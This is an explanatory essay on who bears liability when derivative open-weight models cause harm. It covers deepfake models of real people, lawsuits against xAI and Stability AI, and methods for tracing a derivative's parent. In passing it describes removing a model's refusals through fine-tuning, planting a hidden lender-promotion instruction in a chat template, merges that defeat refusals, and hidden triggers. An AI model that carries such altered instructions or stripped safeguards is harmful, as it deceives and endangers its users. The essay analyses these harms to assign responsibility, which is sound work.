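| SAFE AI Act draft | Who developed the model | Depends on how courts treat derivatives |

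A hobbyist who uses 10²⁰ operations to remove a model's refusals and uploads the result anonymously is far below the AI Act's compute threshold. The Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to the hobbyist either if there is no commercial activity. An American victim could sue for negligence, but would first have to find the hobbyist, who may have no money. The victim's lawyer would then consider suing any company that put the model into a product, and the maker of the original model.

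## Assigning responsibility when a derivative causes harm

Three Tennessee teenagers have already sued the makers of original models over an app allegedly built on them. In March 2026 they sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that its model powered the app, and that someone had used the app to make sexual images of them as girls, according to Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). In July they added Stability AI, alleging that the app relied on its open-weight image models. Stability AI replied that it has "implemented robust safeguards", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The allegations remain unproven.

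A court will decide who has to pay under existing law, but who should be held responsible for a derivative's harm depends on who could have prevented it and when.

### Models made to depict real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person, and people had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Four fifths were LoRA adapters, which someone can train on a home computer from as few as 20 photographs. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 models built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open image model from Black Forest Labs, and found that 96% depicted women. They read names, tags and descriptions but generated no images, so they can't say how many pictures people made or how many were sexual.

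A few people published many of the models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, one had published 975 models, while half had published only one. In total, the uploaders earned only roughly $1,500 in tips from users, or about four cents a model.

Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by putting an innocent picture on the model's page. Hugging Face required the consent of anyone depicted. Hawkins and colleagues checked Stable Diffusion derivatives on both sites and found that 799 of 7,119 on Civitai depicted real people, compared with 11 of 3,872 on Hugging Face. Civitai did enforce its ban on realistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models of that kind.

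In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The models were still there more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

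Prosecutors have gone after websites that publish deepfake images. The US Justice Department seized some in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September, New York's district attorney seized 12 more, which together depicted about 1,200 people (gen-ai.news, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026). These seizures did not target the companies that made the original models.

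### Responsibility follows control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026) argues that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. The originator controls training, testing and the decision to release. A site such as Hugging Face controls what it shows about a file's origin and which security checks it runs. A company that builds a product controls what the model can access and which actions need a person's approval. Users control whether they deliberately misuse it. Several parties may share responsibility for one incident.

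Buytaert uses Drupal, the open-source website-building software he founded, as his example. If someone runs a fraudulent site on Drupal, the project isn't responsible merely because it wrote the code. But it controls how it handles reported security flaws, so it should answer for that.

This principle has different implications for an originator before and after release, because it controls the model fully beforehand and has almost no control over any particular copy afterwards. Buytaert, who describes himself as firmly in favour of open weights, accepts that publication could be the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. He would still let a government block a release only if the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. His test excludes ordinary fraud and abuse, so deepfakes wouldn't meet it. An originator could still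 have a duty to filter its training data, since it controls that too.

Tying responsibility to control is less helpful when a developer has only influence. Alibaba can't stop anyone from changing Qwen's default instructions, but most people never look at them. If only direct control counts, Alibaba isn't responsible for how those instructions affect other people's copies. If influence also counts, someone has to decide how much influence makes Alibaba responsible.

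### Foreseeability, profit and the cheapest precaution

The Tennessee plaintiffs rely on foreseeability. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* quotes their claim that Stability AI's models "would foreseeably be used" to make abuse images unless the company built safeguards into them. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and users complained. The plaintiffs say the company then dropped the restrictions to win those users back.

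Some evidence suggests that the filtering reduced misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that people used Stable Diffusion models less for sexual content when the developer had filtered the training data. But Stable Diffusion 2 was also much less popular than the versions before and after it, so people who wanted such images may have used another version. People also misused Wan, Alibaba's open video model, even though its developers say they filtered out inappropriate material. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan, found that Wan accounted for 61.0% of the videos of celebrities and 70.7% of those of other people.

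Foreseeability alone would make too many people responsible, since even a camera maker can foresee that someone will misuse a camera. It becomes a reasonable standard only if a precaution was also available and would have helped.

Another principle is that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the damage. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing the plaintiffs, accuses Stability AI of putting profits before safety. Civitai had a more direct financial interest, because it sold the virtual currency that users paid as tips. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports that users also paid it as rewards for models of people they named. A company with revenue can also compensate victims or buy insurance. But this principle would mostly excuse the uploaders, who made the models and earned almost nothing.

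Responsibility could also go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. For deepfake models this was probably Civitai, which could check each upload once, whereas the women depicted would have had to search for the models themselves. The move to Hugging Face shows that one site's checks achieve much less if another site doesn't make them. The cheapest cost avoider also isn't always a suitable choice. A payment company can force a website to change its rules within days, but it is unelected and may cut off lawful material too.

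### Five cases

The principles often agree on how responsible someone is for doing wrong on purpose, but they differ more about everyone else and about harms that nobody intended. The table lists who could have acted at each stage.

| Case | Before the original release | When someone makes or shares the derivative | Once people are using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes safeguards on purpose | Originator can filter data and test resistance to fine-tuning | Fine-tuner can refrain; host can refuse the file | Host can remove the file; product company can stop using it |
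| A repackager alters the template | Originator can publish a reference copy | Repackager can disclose the change; host can display it | Product company can compare templates |
| A derivative inherits an unknown defect | Originator can screen data and test the model | Fine-tuner can test the result | Whoever finds the defect can report it |
| An old version has a known flaw | No one knows of it yet | Fine-tuner can check for warnings | Originator can warn people; product company can fix or withdraw the product |
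| Someone merges several models | Each parent's maker can document its model | Person merging them can test the result and name the parents | Host can remove the merge; product company can stop using it |

When someone removes a model's safeguards on purpose, the fine-tuner and the criminal who uses the model bear the most responsibility under every principle except profit. The originator's share depends on what it could have done. *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that developers have rarely tested how open models behave after harmful fine-tuning, and an originator that skipped such a test can hardly say it had no way of knowing. It seems fair to blame an originator for leaving out a precaution that would have lasted, such as filtering documents about biological weapons out of the training data, but unfair to blame it for the removal of refusals, which no one knows how to make permanent.

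Suppose a repackager uploads a smaller copy of Alibaba's Qwen model and adds a line to its chat template telling the model to recommend a particular lender. A budgeting app uses the file, and its customers take out bad loans. The repackager is mainly responsible. The app's maker shares the blame, because it could have compared the template with Qwen's in a few minutes. Alibaba couldn't have known about the change. If the harmful line had been in Qwen's own template, Alibaba would be mainly responsible, even though the repackager had passed it on.

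**An unknown defect.** Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on data that included some illegal material, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). A designer who fine-tuned one to draw wedding invitations couldn't have discovered this from the weights. Outsiders could find the material in the training data, which was public, and CyberScoop cites a 2023 Stanford study that found it. Stability AI was better placed to check because it could have done so before training the model. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI knew about the material.

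Sometimes no available test would find the defect, as when a model picks up a preference from strings of numbers. If responsibility depends on control and foreseeability, the victim then bears the loss. The case for making whoever profits pay is strongest here, because nobody did anything wrong and a company can spread the cost among its customers.

Suppose an originator learns in March that last year's model sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams, a thousandfold error. It fixes the error in its next model but says nothing about the old one. In June, a pharmacy's assistant built on the old model tells a patient the wrong dose. The originator could easily have posted a warning before then. If it had, most of the responsibility would have passed to the company that supplies the assistant, since only that company could change the assistant or take it off the market.

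Merging two models by averaging their weights may produce a model that complies with dangerous requests, even if both original models refuse them. The original developers can't test every possible merge, because even 1,000 models can form 499,500 different pairs. Whoever merges two models can test the result and should be responsible for it. The developer of an original model should also be responsible if the fault was already in that model, for instance because the developer had planted a hidden trigger there.

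### When helping creates liability

An originator may stop helping people if helping makes it liable. Suppose a fix costs $50,000 to produce and would retain customers worth $80,000, so the originator would normally publish it. If publishing it also led courts to treat the originator as in control of every copy, at an expected cost of $200,000 in claims, the originator would do better not to publish. The EU's product liability rules avoid part of this problem if courts ask whether an originator could supply a fix, rather than whether it did.

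The Tennessee case could discourage safety work in another way. The plaintiffs' lawyer Annika Martin told NPR that Stability AI "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in", since it had done so in Stable Diffusion 2. A developer might conclude that never trying a strict safeguard is legally safer than trying one and dropping it later. Courts could reduce this risk by comparing a model's safeguards with those available to any competent developer, instead of with those in the same company's strictest version.

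If only direct control brings responsibility, an originator can avoid responsibility by giving up formal control while keeping its influence. For example, it could stop approving partners by contract and publish recommended settings that everyone adopts anyway. It would still shape what millions of people get, but could truthfully say that it can't stop anyone from doing anything.

One reply is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Under such a rule, publishing a warning, a corrected template or new weights wouldn't by itself make the originator responsible for derivatives. American courts already follow a similar rule for repairs, under which a plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement as evidence that the earlier product was defective. The protection shouldn't cover the original defect or a misleading notice.

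A safe harbour removes the penalty for helping but doesn't require anyone to help. Minimum duties would require it, so the two work better together. The duties would apply whether or not the originator offers updates, so it would gain nothing by staying silent. The main danger is that an originator could attach a vague warning to every model and claim protection, so the warning should have to name the affected versions and describe the fault. Buytaert also worries that only the largest laboratories could satisfy demanding rules, which would shield them from competition. Volunteers who repackage models could reasonably have fewer duties than companies.

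### Finding a derivative's parent

These duties are hard to enforce if nobody knows where a model came from. The Tennessee plaintiffs named one model maker in March and another in July, which suggests that it can be hard to tell from outside which model an app runs on. Hugging Face's records of which models were derived from which are often too incomplete to settle the question.

Investigators can first test whether two models are related at all. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, tried an existing method that asks whether two models' outputs agree more than chance would explain. It found 146 of 160 true pairs of an original model and its derivative, and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. That is very accurate for checking a few suspects. At the same error rate, though, comparing one model with all 2.5 million on Hugging Face would produce about a thousand false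 matches. (A single error is a poor basis for such an estimate, so the true number could be much higher or lower.)

A match doesn't show which model came first. To work that out, Li and colleagues compare the weights of both models with those of a third from the same family, which they call a witness. If models had only two weights, the parent might be at (0, 0), its derivative at (1, 0) and the witness, another derivative, at (0, 1). Measured from the parent, the directions to the other two are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. Measured from the derivative, the directions to the parent and the witness are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent. In real language models, the cosine averaged 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 from the derivative.

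In general the cosine seen from the derivative is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

where ρ is the cosine seen from the parent, and λ is how far the derivative moved from the parent divided by how far the witness did. The method gives the right answer when ρ is less than λ/2. If the derivative moved only a tenth as far as the witness and ρ is 0, the cosine seen from the derivative falls from 0.71 to 0.10, so the two models are harder to tell apart. This could matter for safety cases, because someone can remove refusals with a small amount of training.

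Li and colleagues tested 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, their method identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions, compared with about 77% and 74% for two earlier methods. Averaging over every available witness raised accuracy to 99.4%. The method also worked on copies stored at 8 bits per weight, though many people use smaller files, such as bartowski's recommended file for Qwen3.8-27B, which uses about 5 bits.

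The method was less reliable at telling whether one fine-tune came from another or both came from the same original, with an accuracy of 82.4% after adjusting for how common each case was. A court might need to know which is true before blaming the maker of an intermediate model. For merged models, the method can usually tell that a model came after the original its parents share, but not which models went into it. Li and colleagues measured accuracy against the origins that uploaders had declared, and did not show that the method works when someone alters the weights to hide their origin.

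Investigators also need the weights, and a company that runs a derivative on its own servers can refuse to hand them over unless a court orders it to. Distilled models pose a different problem, because comparing weights identifies the model the student started from. For DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama, the comparison would point to Meta's model even if DeepSeek's training examples caused the fault.

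Identifying a derivative's parent model doesn't show that the parent caused the harm. An investigator should give both models the same inputs. If only the derivative misbehaves, whoever trained it last is more likely to have introduced the fault.

### Duties that match what each party can do

Signing model files would make altered copies easier to spot. A publisher runs a program that reduces a file to a short code, then signs the code with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed since. Changing one character of a template inside a GGUF file would change the code, so the originator's signature would no longer match. A repackager could sign the new file only under its own name, and could state which original it came from. A signature doesn't show that the model is safe, and an anonymous uploader can leave it out. Hosts could clearly mark signed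 files, which fits Buytaert's view that distributors should answer for a file's origin and integrity.

Versioned templates need even less work. If an originator numbers its templates and lists what changed, serving software can warn people whose copy is out of date, though the originator can't make them switch. A repackager that recorded the version number it started from and described its own edits would have a good answer if accused of hiding them.

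Security advisories work well for Drupal. Its security team keeps a reported flaw private while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and advises site owners to upgrade. The process needs to be modified for models because there may be no fix that a derivative can install, in which case publishing the details could help attackers more than users. A useful advisory would list the affected versions, include a harmless test for the flaw, and suggest a workaround, such as a filter or a changed template.

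Advisories also have to reach the people who make or use derivatives. If IBM wrote to the makers of the 18 models derived directly from Granite 3.1, it would depend on them to tell the makers of the other 128 descendants. Hugging Face could display the notice on all 146 pages automatically, since it records which models derive from which, but it would miss derivatives whose makers never declared a parent model.

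**Testing before release** is the only duty that applies while the originator still has full control. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access, watches for unexpected uses and can still change its safeguards or plans. The developer could also let outsiders try harmful fine-tuning during this period. Staged release causes delay, and testers may not think of what millions of users will try.

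**Incident contacts** give people somewhere to report a fault, but they do little good unless someone is required to reply. Contacts also differ in what they can provide. In the suit against xAI, one plaintiff says a man used the company's hosted chatbot, Grok, to make abuse images of her, and that xAI never answered investigators' repeated requests for his internet address. Stability AI would have no such record for a model running on someone's own computer. A duty to keep and hand over records therefore suits companies that host models. An originator's contact is mainly useful for reports of defects.

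Anonymous uploaders are the hardest to reach. A host could require verified contact details from anyone whose models together pass, say, 10,000 downloads, a limit most hobbyists would stay below. The deepfake models on Civitai averaged about 430 downloads each. At that average, the person who uploaded 975 of them would have passed the limit with the 24th.
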